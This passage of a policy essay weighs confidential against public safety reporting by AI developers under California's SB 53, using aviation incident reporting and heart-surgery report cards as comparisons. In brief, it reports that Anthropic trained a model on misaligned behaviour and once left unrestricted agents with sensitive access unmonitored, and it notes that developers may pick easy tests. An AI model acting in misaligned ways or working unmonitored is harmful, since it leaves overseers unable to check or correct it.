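The best argument for confidentiality is that it may produce better information. A developer that expects the press to report every bad result may run fewer difficult tests, or have a lawyer help write its reports. California's deadline for incident reports starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid filing by not looking for incidents.

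Aviation offers evidence that protecting people who report mistakes encourages reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes in confidence and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before to 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from confidentiality, immunity or the new duty.

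NASA's aviation safety reporting system suggests that people will report candidly without everything they say being kept secret. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then puts a large selection of the reports in a database that anyone can search, so the public can learn what goes wrong in cockpits without learning which pilots were involved.

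Heart surgery shows that confidential comparison can work, and that publication can distort behaviour. In the early 1990s, surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their results privately and visited one another's hospitals. Deaths after bypass operations fell to 24% below the expected number. New York published death rates for its hospitals and later its surgeons, and the state's rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But Massachusetts, which published nothing at the time, had a comparable decline, so publication may not explain New York's. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that public report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led surgeons and hospitals to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result.

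An AI developer could respond to published scores similarly, by choosing tests its models are likely to pass. Legislators could reduce the temptation by fixing some tests in advance or letting outsiders choose them. Another reason to keep test questions private, according to ISED, is that published ones may end up in the training data of later models and make their scores meaningless.

There is little evidence on whether confidentiality makes AI developers more candid, and it is mixed. Anthropic was franker about its uncertainty in the private version of its August report than in the public one, as the candour argument predicts. Yet the public version still included many admissions that a cautious lawyer might have cut. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including that Anthropic trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that, in one instance,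 nobody was monitoring unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

The aviation and medical cases support keeping raw reports and individuals' names private, but they give much weaker support for hiding a company's overall findings. An air traffic controller may be the only person who knows about a near miss, and a promise of confidentiality may be the only way to learn of it. But a frontier developer is a large organisation with a legal duty to assess its models, and a state can check whether it has done so.

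### Whether regulators can replace public checking

Confidential tiers would do less harm if officials could do everything that outsiders would have done. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California is implementing SB 53 a year after its passage. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report supports the law but concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, and to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has yet to decide how to sort incident reports by urgency.

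METR's work gives an idea of the labour involved. Its assessment of research speed at Anthropic ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and addressed one main question. Anthropic's risk report covers four kinds of threat. A regulator that spent 11 weeks on each would need 44 weeks per company, so five companies would keep more than four teams busy all year. METR also interviewed researchers and had internal training data, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries.

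The state has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it oversees. *Trust but Verify* had 18 writers and advisers, of whom one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. More money would help the state compete, but building a staff as varied as the readers of a public report would take years.

Staff alone are not enough either. The FDA had far more device experts than California has AI experts, and it had the stapler reports. But no one outside the agency could see those reports and ask why it had not acted.

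California's first anonymised incident report, due from 1 January 2027, will give outsiders a limited look at the Office's work. The Office could also include how many reports it received, how long it took to review them and how often it asked a developer for more information. Outsiders could use those figures to start checking the regulator without learning anything about any model.
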